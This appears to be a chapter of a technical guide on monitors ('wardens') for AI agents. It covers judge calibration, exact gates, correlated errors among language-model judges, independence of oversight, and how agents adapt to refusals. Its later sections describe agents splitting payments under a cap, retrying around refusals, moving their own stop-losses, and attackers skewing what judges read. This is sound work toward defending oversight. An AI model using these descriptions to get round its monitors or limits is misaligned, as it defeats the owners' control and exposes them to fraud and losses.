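Ray had 23 judges score the same 132 instructions from AgentDojo, 97 of them ordinary user requests and 35 of them goals that attackers try to plant. The judges included open models, closed models and a classifier sold for content safety. Their AUC ranged from 66.0% to 85.8%, and larger models were not consistently better.

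When Ray calibrated the judges to a 5% miss rate, they all blocked everything. The small sample caused this, not the judges. Half of the 35 violations went into calibration, and with 17 or 18 examples, k is 0.9 or 0.95, which rounds down to zero.

With a target miss rate of 10%, k is 1, so the threshold is the lowest score of any violation in the calibration half. At that threshold, Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, missed about 1% of violations but blocked 78% of permitted requests (95% interval 66% to 90%). With a 20% target, it missed 13.8% of violations, though the true rate could plausibly be as high as 26.4%.

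A larger sample helps but does not solve the problem. Ray also used AgentHarm, a benchmark with 176 harmful tasks and 176 benign ones. At the 10% target, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini missed 5% of the harmful tasks and blocked 44% of the benign ones, while Cohere's Command A missed 3% and blocked 38%. On a hand-picked set of 60 tool calls, a 7-billion-parameter model missed 6.4% of violations but blocked only 3% of permitted calls.

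The false-block rate that comes with a low miss rate therefore depends mostly on how easily the judge can distinguish violations using the information it has. In the AgentDojo test the judges had only the wording of each instruction, and some of the attackers' goals look harmless without knowing who asked. A deployed judge with the full context might do much better than 78%, though it might also do worse than its reputation suggests. Llama Guard 3, the content-safety classifier, caught 85% of the violations in the hand-picked set but only 54% of the planted goals in AgentDojo, with a false-block rate of about 10% on both. An owner has to test a judge on violations of the rule it will enforce, at the miss rate the warden needs.

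### Use exact checks wherever the rule allows

If records can show whether an action breaks a rule, an exact check avoids this trade-off and may also help the agent do its job. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) tested this in *Reason Less, Verify More*, using the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark. The airline's policy forbids certain cancellations, but the cancellation tool carries out any request in the right format. In 78% of the failures they observed, the agent left the database in the wrong state and no tool reported an error.

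They added four short checks, or *gates*, each of which reads the database before the agent changes it. One gate blocks a cancellation unless the fare, timing, insurance and flight status allow it. The others cover baggage, the number of passengers, and changes to records the agent has not read. When a gate blocks a change, the agent receives the reason and can try something else.

With GPT-4o mini as the agent, the success rate over 50 tasks rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. A repeat with 15 new runs per task gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The agent also became more consistent, completing 26% of tasks in all five of the original runs, up from 8%. GPT-5.2, a stronger model, improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, though the researchers did not repeat that test.

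Success rose because a forbidden cancellation usually ruins the task as well as breaking the rule. Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks in which a gate refused something. In one task, where the user lies to get a cancellation, agents with the gates acted correctly in all 16 attempts, while no setup without gates did so more than once in 16. The gate looks up the booking, so the user's lie doesn't affect the result of the check.

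The gates had failures of their own:

- The cancellation gate was right in all 161 of its refusals, but the baggage gate was right in only 2 of 42. A gate applies its code exactly, and the code may misstate the policy.
- In one task the agent kept running into the same refusal and never found a permitted solution. With GPT-5.2, three tasks in which gates fired went worse than before.
- On a set of retail tasks, success slipped from 62.5% to 57.8%, a difference that could be chance. The retail tools already refuse forbidden changes, and a bug in the gates blocked some corrected requests.
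- On a benchmark of function calls, the gate never fired in 200 cases.

The gates also let a call through if their own code crashes, which a warden must never do.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), reports a less encouraging result from one study of tool-using agents. Blocking 94% of unsafe actions still left fewer than 5% of tasks both safe and correct in most settings, because the agents found other unsafe routes. The choice of who writes the gates also needs care, because on one benchmark cited in the survey, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from English into a formal planning language had the right meaning.

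The email rule also has an exact substitute, which lets the agent write only to approved people once it has opened a customer's file. Like Schneider's "no message after a file read", the substitute blocks many harmless emails, so the owner should compare how many it blocks with how many a judge would block at the miss rate the email rule requires. If the judge would refuse 40% of permitted emails, the substitute may well block fewer, and it has no miss rate for the data it covers.

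### Whether the judge must be as capable as the agent

Some rules, such as "Do nothing that would seriously harm a customer", have no exact substitute. This rule covers plans whose harm appears only several steps later, and a judge cannot assess a plan it cannot follow. A judge less capable than the agent will miss some violations, while an equally capable judge gives the owner a second powerful system to worry about.

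Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, formalize the first half of this dilemma. They assume that some cryptographic puzzles can't be solved without a set amount of computation. They prove that, for some models, there are harmful prompts that no filter much faster than the model can distinguish from innocent ones, because only the model runs long enough to work out what the prompt asks for.

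A second theorem covers filters that read the model's answers. For any model, there is another, about as fast, that gives answers harmful by some standard. No efficient filter can tell these answers from the original model's, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. So giving the judge more computing power does not always let it detect harmful answers.

These theorems show that no filter of this kind works for every possible model. They do not show that filters fail on the models people use, and Ball and colleagues accept that the models in their proofs may be contrived. The second theorem defines harm by a standard that neither the model nor the filter has access to, whereas a judge looking for medical details in an email is in a much better position. Exact wardens avoid the problem because they check the payment itself, and an $11,000 payment is over the limit however well someone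 hides the instruction to make it.

A judge with a narrow question may also need less ability than the agent. In one of Ray's smaller tests, models with 9 billion and 70 billion parameters had the same AUC of 92%, and a 3-billion-parameter model clearly outperformed one with 8 billion. But this reply gets weaker as the rule gets broader. To apply a rule like "do no serious harm", the judge has to foresee roughly what the agent can foresee.

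### A capable judge without goals

The second half of the dilemma is how to trust a judge as capable as the agent. If developers train the judge the same way as the agent, it may also acquire unwanted goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes building a "Scientist AI", a system that understands the world well enough to predict what an action will cause but has no goals. As a guardrail, it would block an action if the probability of violating the safety rule exceeded some threshold under any plausible interpretation of that rule. For example, if lawyers disagree about whether a job title is private data, the guardrail would apply the strictest plausible reading.

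Bengio, Richardson and colleagues set out the formal case in July in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026). Two features of the training are meant to keep the predictor from acquiring goals. First, the training data separates established facts from things people have said. An ordinary sentence from the internet is recorded as "someone claimed X", and the system has to estimate whether X is true. It therefore learns to explain what people write, including their lies and ambitions, rather than to imitate it.

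Second, training never rewards the system for the effects of its predictions. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded, gives the example of a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the match to prove himself right. A system that learns only from a fixed set of past data gains nothing by influencing the future.

To decide on an action, the guardrail estimates the probability of harm if the action goes ahead, p, and if it does not, p₀. It blocks when the action raises the log-odds of harm by more than a threshold α:

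log(p ÷ (1 − p)) − log(p₀ ÷ (1 − p₀)) > α.

Suppose sending an email raises the chance of a privacy breach from 0.1% to 2%. The odds rise about twentyfold, so a guardrail set to block anything that raises the odds more than tenfold would stop the email. Because the measure is relative, the same guardrail would allow an action that raises the chance of harm from 50% to 80%, which only quadruples the odds. An owner who cares about the absolute risk would need a second limit on the probability itself.

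The main theorem bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would cause serious harm even behind its own guardrail:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

If all possible predictors are grouped by how well they do on the training objective, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group before training. C is the most that training can multiply this share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many false all-clears that fit together, and that C is modest because nothing in training rewards such all-clears. The safety case depends on those two arguments. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes it as a formal case that relies on assumptions, with experiments proposed to test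 them.

For a warden, the most important limit is that the theorem doesn't cover honest one-off mistakes, and one such mistake is enough to send private data to a stranger. A judge without goals still has a miss rate, and its misses accumulate over a hundred attempts. Perfectly accurate probabilities would bring its error rates down to Ray's frontier for the information it has, but no lower. The proposal removes one reason to distrust a capable judge, but the owner would still have to measure the others.

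Ball and colleagues object that if a guardrail is as capable as the agent and uses similar computing power, there is no obvious reason to use the untrusted agent at all. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Bengio answers that companies are building such agents anyway, and that blocking a bad action requires only predicting its harm. His next research step is to design an agent on the same principles. If that succeeds, the objection would be partly right, because owners could then replace the untrusted agent.

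Other critics doubt that the predictor would stay free of goals. A reader commenting on *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* on the forum LessWrong argued that a powerful enough system will form hypotheses about itself, and that something equivalent to persistent goals could arise wherever its model of the world is wrong. Bengio and colleagues reply that a hidden goal would have to show up in the system's explanations or in a sustained pattern of wrong predictions, which training penalises. They concede that the system might hold beliefs it cannot put into words, and that they have not fully solved how to draw these out.

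Predictions can also change what they predict, an old problem with AI "oracles" that *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) raises again. Bengio and colleagues address it by having the system treat the release of a prediction as an event with its own consequences. The effect is extreme in a warden, because a verdict of "harmful" prevents the action and nobody finds out whether it would have done harm. The owner therefore has to estimate false blocks by having people examine a random sample of refusals. This applies to every judge, whether or not it has goals.

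The Scientist AI is still under development. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026) reports that the Scientist AI's first job will be to watch other companies' models and block actions that are too risky, and that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Until then, an owner who needs a judge has to choose an ordinary model and calibrate it on known violations.

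## Keep the warden independent of the agent it stops

An owner who settles for an ordinary model as a judge may well choose the one that already runs the agent. A misleading email that fools the agent will then probably fool the judge too. This is a *common-cause failure*, a single fault that disables both the agent's own safeguards and the warden. Exact wardens can fail this way too. If the payments agent and its warden look up a supplier's bank details in the same database, one wrong entry sends the money to the wrong account, and the warden doesn't stop the payment.

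Independence has several parts, and a warden can have some of them and lack others. The owner can check each part separately:

| Part | How the warden loses it | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Code and hardware | The agent fills the disk they share, and the warden crashes | Stop the agent's machine and see whether the warden still works |
| Data feeds | Both read the same price feed, and it freezes | Trace every value the warden tests back to its origin |
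| Underlying model and training data | Both misread the same message | Count the violations that both miss |
| Credentials | The agent's login can edit the warden's files | Try to change a total with that login |
| Power to change limits | Whoever wants a payment made can raise the cap | List everyone who can change the cap, its units or its formula |
| Power to restart | A scheduler restarts the agent after a halt | Halt the agent and see what can start it again |
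| People | The warden's maintainer earns a bonus on the agent's results | Find out who pays and promotes the maintainer |

Credentials, limits, restarts and pay matter even when nothing is broken, because somebody who wants a payment to go through can use them deliberately.

### What shared failures cost

Suppose two monitors each miss 1 violation in 100. If their failures are independent, both miss the same violation 1 time in 10,000. Reliability engineers correct this figure with the *beta-factor model*, which assumes that a fixed fraction of each monitor's failures comes from causes that disable both. They call the fraction β, but that letter already stands for a judge's miss rate, so call it c. If each monitor has miss rate p, then

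chance that both miss = c × p + ((1 − c) × p)².

The first term covers shared failures, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. With p = 1% and c = 10%, the terms are 0.001 and 0.000081, so about 1 violation in 1,000 gets past both monitors. That is roughly ten times the rate for two monitors that fail independently.

Because the first term dominates, adding monitors hardly helps. Three independent monitors would all miss 1 violation in a million, but three that share the same tenth of their failures still all miss about 1 in 1,000. Halving each monitor's separate failures also changes little. But cutting the shared fraction from 10% to 1% reduces the violations that both monitors in a pair miss to about 1 in 5,000.

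### How often different models make the same mistake

For language models, the shared fraction can be far above a tenth. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested four language-model judges and a set of 174 text-matching rules on 1,119 agent actions, 560 of which a monitor should have blocked. In the results below, referring an action to a human counts as catching it.

| Pair | Missed alone | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
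|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| The rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

When one of these two judges missed a violation, the other missed it about half the time. The beta-factor model needs a shared fraction of about 46% to reproduce that result. Both judges were Anthropic models, but changing vendor made little difference, since a DeepSeek judge's misses coincided with those of the Anthropic and OpenAI judges nearly as strongly.

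Pairing a judge with the rules worked much better, presumably because matching text fails for different reasons than reading it does. But the rules missed 52.9% of the violations in a set of cloud-administration tasks they weren't written for. Adding rules for cloud systems cut their overall miss rate by about a fifth, but caught nothing that three judges together had missed. On risky commands collected by another team, the rules' misses also overlapped with the judges', though less than the judges' misses overlapped with one another. Nobody in these tests tried to evade the monitors, so an adaptive agent could do more damage.

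Larger panels have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means identical errors. A standard formula converts a correlation r among k judges into a number of independent votes:

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r) = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2.

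The result never exceeds 1 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.6, however many such judges the owner adds. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. People also often disagree about these questions, so the figures may not apply to a clear safety rule.

Pairwise correlations can also understate how often a whole panel fails. In Chen (2026), *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, all 67 models from 21 providers failed the same 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlation of every pair predicted 2.3%.

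Better models may not solve this. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues also found that models overrated weaker models when grading them, because a grader marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same one.

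The central difficulty when one model watches another is that both may make the same mistake. If the agent proposes a violation because it has misunderstood something, a similar model acting as warden is likely to approve it for the same reason, so their agreement is weak evidence that the action is safe.

Choosing a judge from another family helps a little. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate the rate at which two models are both wrong from their error rates, p₁ and p₂, and the correlation r:

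both wrong = p₁ × p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)).

They tested 15 open models with simple classifiers that read each model's internal activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose slightly. They conclude that family is a poor basis for choosing a judge because error rates matter more.

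This conclusion depends on error rates being high, as they were in those tests. At the low miss rates a warden needs, the first term nearly vanishes and the correlation matters more. For two judges that each miss 1%, lowering r from 0.36 to 0.26 would reduce joint misses from about 1 in 270 to 1 in 370. That is a useful improvement, but still far from the 1 in 10,000 that independent judges would achieve. The estimate also assumes that correlations measured on weak judges hold for strong ones.

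The owner should therefore pair a judge with an exact check wherever possible, and compare candidate judges by how many known violations both the judge and the agent's own safeguards miss. Gorbett and colleagues also describe a test that needs no known violations. The owner asks both models whether a message contains private data and, separately, whether it contains none. If both models answer yes to both questions, they have certainly made the same mistake. The test cannot detect a mistake that both models make consistently across the two questions.

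The owner also has to keep track of which model is answering. For one of Yang's judges, 50 of 112 batches went to a different version from the one requested, and in 36 of those the change was visible only in a log field. A similar substitution could replace a judge chosen for its difference from the agent with one that lacks that difference.

Asking several AI models to write the warden's code doesn't guarantee independence either. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study of twelve models and 224 programming problems in which programs by different models failed the same tests far more often than expected by chance. Combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as expected.

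### Count sources of data

Even monitors with nothing else in common will fail together if they read the same false record. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) gives the example of a forged invoice with the attacker's bank account on it. Three strong judges that all read the invoice are in effect one judge. Three cheaper judges can do better if one reads the invoice, another reads the company's own supplier records, and the third reads the supplier's portal.

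Zanolini tested this with twelve small models from four families, each reading one of three sources. Every deception that reliably led monitors to approve a fraud came through one source and affected only the monitors that read it. A rule that required approval from readers of at least two sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments on new data. The best rule that only counted votes blocked 7.4% and was no safer.

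In one test, only the models that read a single source approved a correct payment, so no rule for combining the twelve models' decisions could have been both safe and useful against everything Zanolini tried. Adding a plain program that compares the payment's fields with the records solved that problem for the attacks measured. None of these monitors would catch a payment that matches all the records but that nobody should have requested.

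Accountants have long compared the purchase order, the delivery note and the invoice before paying. The records have to come from different sources as well as be kept in different places. If a clerk copies new bank details from the supplier's email into the company's records, both records come from one source. A trading warden has the same problem when it calculates losses from the agent's price feed, because neither can detect new losses if the feed freezes.

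### What the rules for plants and brokers require

Industrial engineers have written some of these requirements into standards. IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511 adapts it for process plants such as refineries. A plant's ordinary control system, which plays the agent's part here, does not have to meet the safety standard itself if its owner satisfies four conditions, according to IEC text that Omron, a manufacturer of control equipment, reproduces. The owner must:

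- assume that the control system fails dangerously more than once in 100,000 hours
- demonstrate that it achieves the failure rate assumed
- identify all its reasonably foreseeable dangerous failures
- keep it separate and independent from every safety-related system

An owner can meet the last condition for an AI agent by building the warden properly. It is much harder to list all the foreseeable ways the agent might fail, and the warden's design may depend on that list.

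IEC 61511 has a clause on preventing common-cause failures between layers of protection. Under the standard, a plant can count its control system as one such layer, but for no more than a tenfold reduction in risk, according to Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast*. The podcast also says that a hot standby, a spare controller ready to take over, is not redundancy. A spare that runs the same program would repeat the same mistake.

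The warden and the agent should also have separate staff. When one integrated system handles both control and safety, the same people may design and modify both parts. The 61508 Association (2023) therefore calls for separate teams, documents and procedures. It also points out that engineers change control systems far more often than safety systems. An agent that learns changes even more often, so its developers should not be able to alter the warden as part of a routine update.

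Financial regulation focuses on who can set limits. Rule 15c3-5, which Knight Capital broke in 2012, requires a broker with market access to check orders before they go out. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) requires these checks to be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", with limited exceptions. A customer who trades through the broker therefore cannot set the limits on its own orders. The broker must also allow only authorised people to access the trading systems.

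A broker may buy its risk software from an independent supplier if it keeps exclusive control of the software and does more to vet it than take the supplier's word, according to JD Supra's *SEC Issues FAQs on Rule 15c3-5 for Broker Dealers with Market Access*. It may hand over specific regulatory checks only to a customer that is itself a broker-dealer, is better placed to run them and is not trading for its own account. In 2014 the SEC alleged that Wedbush Securities had failed to keep direct and exclusive control over settings in the platforms that sent customers' orders to the market, according to Advanced Trading's *SEC Charges Against Wedbush Securites Raise Issues With Direct Risk Controls*.

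Exclusive control keeps outsiders from changing the limits, but the term doesn't specify who inside the firm may change the limits or the firm's method of measuring risk.

### The London Whale

JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012 on trades that its own risk limits should have restrained. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations described the losses in its 2013 report, *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*. The bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested its surplus deposits, held a large portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies can repay their debts. The positions were so big that other traders called the man behind them the London Whale.

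One of the office's limits was $95 million of *value at risk*, an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only one day in twenty. In January 2012 the office breached this limit and pushed the whole bank over the bank-wide limit of $125 million. The bank temporarily raised the bank-wide limit to $140 million. At the end of the month it also let the office replace the model that calculated value at risk.

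Under the new model, the office's value at risk fell from $132 million to $66 million, which ended the breach although the traders had not made the portfolio any safer. The office could then add positions without exceeding its limit, and over the first quarter the portfolio's net size rose from $51 billion to $157 billion.

An analyst in the investment office had developed the new model. It relied on spreadsheets into which staff copied data by hand, and it contained formula errors. According to the bank's own investigation, one formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made prices look about half as volatile. The bank withdrew the model in May and went back to the old one, which raised the office's reported average value at risk for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

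The monitor still compared a number with a limit every day, but the number no longer meant the same thing. The office also breached its risk limits and warning levels more than 330 times from January to April, and none of those breaches forced it to stop trading. A warden that halted trading automatically would have dealt with those breaches, but it would have relied on the same $66 million figure as everyone else.

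The payments cap has the same weakness. It allows $10,000 per recipient per day, so it depends on what counts as one recipient. If somebody changes the definition from a company to a bank account, a supplier with five accounts can receive $50,000 a day, with the cap still at $10,000 and no breach in the log. So the owner has to protect the definitions, units and formulas behind a limit as carefully as the limit itself.

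Sometimes a measure is wrong and the owner should replace it. The people whose results improve under the new measure should not build or approve it. The owner can also run both measures for a few months and enforce whichever is stricter. At JPMorgan this would have kept the office in breach and forced someone to explain why the two figures differed by half.

### A trading agent that cannot change its own limits

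Software can enforce part of this separation. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes automatic checks that widen or narrow an agent's permissions, but never beyond a ceiling set by the person the agent works for. If the permissions shrink while an order is queued, the system rejects the order and the agent needs new permission. Shajari tested the design only with a simulated broker.

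*AllPath* (Zhang, 2026) describes a trading agent that ran for weeks under similar restrictions, trading simulated money at live market prices. The agent, a set of Claude models, talks with its operator and reviews its trading every night. Ordinary code watches prices and carries out the trading rules, and fixed caps apply to every order.

The agent cannot place an order directly or approve its own proposals. Only the human operator can change the caps, the choice of models and the access keys. The agent may propose new trading rules, but the code rejects any proposal that would also change how much autonomy a strategy has or whether it is active. If the account falls too far below its peak, the agent's changes need human approval again until a person resets the system.

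For the first two and a half weeks, the operator checked every change the agent proposed in the nightly review. The operator approved four of the six and rejected two. The code had found nothing wrong with either rejected change, but both would have made the agent buy shares after a price rise, and the operator expected the price to fall back.

For the next five weeks, changes from the nightly review took effect as soon as they passed the code's checks, and all 56 did. The agent added 19 rules, and the operator later removed 11 of them, typically after about eight days. Zhang cautions that removing a rule does not prove it was wrong. But the figures do show that the code protected the limits and did not assess whether a trade was sensible, which is roughly what to expect from a warden.

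Two faults got past all the checks. In the first, a strategy capped a holding at "12", meaning 12%, but the system recorded 12% as 0.12, so no holding could ever reach the cap. This was a small-scale version of the London Whale's problem, and the agent itself found it during a nightly review. In the second, four strategies stayed marked as drafts for days. The code did not monitor drafts, so their stop-losses (orders to sell if the price falls too far) were not active, although every screen displayed the strategies as normal. The operator noticed, and the system now labels any strategy it isn't monitoring.

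AllPath's separation is also narrow. It covers only the caps and the frozen settings, which the agent cannot change. On strategies that the operator has allowed to trade automatically, the agent can rewrite a rule, and the code may then place an order that no human has seen. The agent could also move its own stop-losses, and it moved four closer to the market price and five further away. A stop-loss that the agent can move is part of its strategy and cannot serve as a hard invariant.

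The automatic brake on the agent's autonomy never triggered, so nobody knows how well it works. The evidence also comes from a single system with one operator, Zhang, who helped build it and write the paper. This hardly matters while the money is simulated, but with real money Zhang would both set the caps and profit when the agent trades more, and nothing in the software would prevent Zhang from raising the caps after a good month.

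## Examine how the strategy agent adapts to the warden

A strategy agent changes its behaviour in response to experience, including the warden's refusals. Some of the resulting changes comply with the wording of a limit but defeat its purpose.

The simplest adaptation is a retry. The payments agent proposes to pay a $14,000 invoice, and the warden refuses and returns an error message. The agent treats this like any other failed tool call and tries something else, perhaps paying $7,000 today and $7,000 tomorrow. It can do this without intending to get around the warden, because it is still trying to finish its task and the warden has blocked the obvious way.

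Training can have the same effect more slowly. Suppose the company keeps training the agent with rewards based on the value of the invoices it settles, so attempts that the warden blocks earn nothing. If one attempt in a thousand settles an oversized invoice by a route the cap doesn't cover, training makes that route more common. The agent doesn't need to know that the warden exists for this to happen.

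Oh and colleagues prove that an agent behind a perfect filter gains nothing by proposing unsafe actions, but their theorem covers only the failures that the filter is built to detect. Harm that the filter doesn't measure counts as permitted, so training can still reward it.

An agent that plans deliberately predicts how the warden will respond and chooses its actions accordingly. The log may not show whether the agent adapted through planning, retries or training, since a split payment looks the same in each case. A wider cap would block the payment in all three. But retries and training give some warning because they leave a trail of refused attempts, whereas a planning agent may find a way through the first time.

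### Where the harm goes

The forms of adaptation are easier to defend against when sorted by what changes:

| What changes | In the payments example | Matching defence |
|---|---|---|
| Harm moves to something the invariant doesn't measure | The agent stops overpaying and signs bad long-term contracts | Measure the company's actual losses, and add limits for whatever turns up |
| Harm arrives in pieces below the threshold | Five payments of $9,000 replace one of $45,000 | Add up over more recipients or a longer period |
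| Harm takes a path the warden doesn't cover | Money leaves through the nightly batch file | Close every path except the one through the warden |
| The warden's inputs change | New supplier records make one firm look like five | Take each input from a source the agent cannot alter |
| The limit or its owners come under pressure | Staff hear every week how many discounts the cap has cost | Keep the power to raise the cap away from people who gain from the agent's results |
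| Halting becomes too costly to use | Nobody else remembers how to pay the suppliers | Keep a second way of doing the work, and practise halting |

People do these things too. At JPMorgan, the London Whale's office changed the formula behind its risk limit and ended a breach without reducing its risk.

Harm that doesn't violate the invariant is the hardest to defend against, because the warden's log shows nothing wrong while it happens. To catch it, the owner has to look at something the warden doesn't check, such as the year's losses or a random sample of approved payments.

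Halting the agent becomes more disruptive over time, which is easy to overlook because it results from the agent doing its job well. When the agent handles one payment in twenty, a halt takes up somebody's afternoon. When it handles all of them and the accounts staff have moved on, a halt stops the business. The owner then has a reason to widen the limits or to restart the agent before anyone has found out what went wrong. Halting the agent every few months, on a day the owner chooses, shows whether the company can still manage without it.

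### Splitting payments under the $10,000 cap

Suppose a fraudster sends the company an invoice for $45,000, and the agent believes it is real. The warden refuses a single payment of $45,000. The invoice lists five bank accounts, so the agent pays $9,000 into each. The warden allows every payment because each account has its own daily total, and the company loses $45,000.

A wider invariant adds each new payment v to everything the company has already paid out on day w:

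spent(everyone, w) + v ≤ 30,000.

The first three payments now total $27,000. A fourth would make it $36,000, so the warden refuses it. This cap still compares a counter with a fixed number, so Ray's method for checking in advance whether a rule can ever fire also applies to it.

The wider cap also blocks legitimate work. On the last working day of the month, the company owes 20 established suppliers $4,000 each. Each payment is well under $10,000, but the warden stops the payments after seven, at $28,000, and 13 suppliers must wait. Raising the daily total to $80,000 would let them all through, but on a quiet day it would also let through the whole $45,000 fraud. Even a daily total of $30,000 permits $900,000 over 30 days, so the owner may want a monthly total as well.

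A more selective rule would cap only the daily total going to recipients that the company first paid within the last 30 days. With the cap at $10,000, the warden allows one $9,000 payment to the new accounts and refuses the second, while the 20 established suppliers still get their money. The rule slows business with new suppliers, and it doesn't protect against payments to an account that the company first paid more than 30 days ago.

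The owner can replay each candidate rule on past payments and count the refusals. But a replay assumes the agent would have made the same proposals with the rule in force.

### Recordings do not show how the agent responds to refusals

Ray proves that this assumption can fail badly (Proposition 2), using two imaginary systems that each make two proposals. In both systems, the first proposal is a violation with some probability, say 10%, and the judge gives every proposal the same score. If the warden allows the first proposal, the second is always harmless, so recordings of the two systems made without a warden are statistically identical.

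The systems differ only after a refusal, when the first always proposes something harmless but the second proposes another violation 10% of the time. If the owner accepts no violations, the warden must refuse the first proposal in both systems, because the judge cannot tell harmless proposals from violations. The warden can then allow the next proposal in the first system but must refuse again in the second. It blocks an average of 0.9 harmless proposals per run in the first system and 1.8 in the second.

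So two agents with the same judge scores and the same unmonitored behaviour can need different amounts of intervention. The owner cannot work out from that data which agent they have, however many runs it includes.

An owner who does know how the agent responds can do better. Ray's Theorem 3 covers agents whose responses fit a model with a finite number of states. It turns the search for the best warden into a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software can solve. The answer never needs more than two fixed strategies, with a random choice between them at the start of each run. Each strategy blocks an action when

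λ × p − b × (1 − p) ≥ Γ.

Here p is the probability that the action is a violation, λ is the loss from a violation, b is the loss from refusing a harmless action, and Γ is how much greater the expected loss over the rest of the run is after a refusal than after an approval. Static error rates describe the case where Γ is zero.

Suppose a violation carries a loss of 20, a false block carries a loss of 1, and an action has a 5% chance of being a violation. The left side is 20 × 0.05 − 0.95 = 0.05, so a warden blocks the action if it ignores the future. If a refusal tends to trigger retries that add a loss of 0.3, letting the action through has the lower expected loss. This reasoning suits a judge, whose owner has already accepted some misses. For a hard invariant, the loss from a violation is effectively infinite, so the warden refuses whatever the agent will do next.

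Ray's worked example shows how much a warden can gain by remembering its own refusals. After a refusal, the agent makes a second proposal, and the judge gives it the same score in every run. But it is a violation 60% of the time if the refused proposal looked suspicious, and only 2% of the time if the refused proposal looked innocent. Three wardens each keep the chance of a violation to 5% per run:

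| What the warden uses | Harmless proposals blocked per run |
|---|---|
| Its full history, including its refusals | 0.55 |
| The current score and step | 0.86 |
| One fixed threshold on the score | 1.14 |

Real agents don't come with a model of their responses, so the owner has to switch the warden on and see what happens.

### What happened when Ray switched the warden on

Ray reran a 7-billion-parameter agent on AgentDojo, the benchmark of planted instructions. Each condition had 949 runs. In two conditions, a judge scored every tool call before it ran, and a gate dropped the calls that scored too high.

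| | No gate | Lenient gate | Strict gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 45 | 30 | 4 |
| Tool calls blocked | 0% | 12% | 78% |
| Tasks completed | 25.4% | 24.3% | 18.0% |

The strict gate prevented most of the attacks, but only by blocking nearly four calls in five. The harm to ordinary work was clearest on a set of office tasks where no attack had succeeded even without a gate. The strict gate still blocked 85% of the calls there, and the completion rate fell from 26.4% to 16.3%. The lenient gate did little harm to ordinary work, but its apparent benefit across the whole benchmark could be due to chance.

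Good results in a static test did not reliably carry over either. In the banking tasks, Gemma 2 9B, Ray's reference judge for the static comparison, blocked up to 35% of calls, but successful attacks fell only from 12 to 9, which could easily be due to chance. Task completion fell from 41% to 33%.

Ray also repeated the 389 runs in which attacks had sometimes succeeded, and compared the outcomes task by task. 34 attacks succeeded only without the strict gate, and 5 succeeded only with it. For the lenient gate, the figures were 29 and 22. Ray suggests that a refusal changes what the agent does next, which sometimes leads it into a different attack.

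Chance probably accounts for some of these cases. With no gate, 45 attacks succeeded against the same agent on the same 389 tasks in the first round and 38 in the second, so some outcomes change between rounds even without a gate. The 22 attacks under the lenient gate are therefore weaker evidence of feedback than they appear. They are still a good reason to count successful attacks with the gate running, because subtracting the blocked attacks from the old total would miss any new ones.

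### When somebody is trying to mislead the judge

Retries and training can weaken a warden without an opponent. An attacker who can change some of what a judge reads can do so on purpose, and Ray's Theorem 5 bounds the damage. Suppose the owner has calibrated the judge on ordinary violations, so that the chance of any miss in a run is at most δ. Let η be the most that the attacker can add to the miss rate for each action, at any threshold, by changing the judge's view of the action but not the action itself. Over a run of up to H actions,

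chance of any miss ≤ δ + H × η.

With δ = 5%, 20 actions and η = 1%, the bound is

0.05 + 20 × 0.01 = 0.25.

One extra percentage point per action has raised the guaranteed upper bound on risk from 5% to 25%. At 95 actions the bound reaches 100% and guarantees nothing. The true risk may be lower, but the owner can no longer rely on the certificate to show it.

The owner can restore the original 5% by calibrating to a stricter target, but only if η is very small. Over 20 actions, a total of 5% allows 0.25% for each action. If the owner has established that η is at most 0.1%, the judge has to meet a target of 0.15% instead. The owner then needs at least 666 known violations, up from 399, to avoid blocking everything. If η is 1%, it exceeds the 0.25% allowance, and this method can only block everything.

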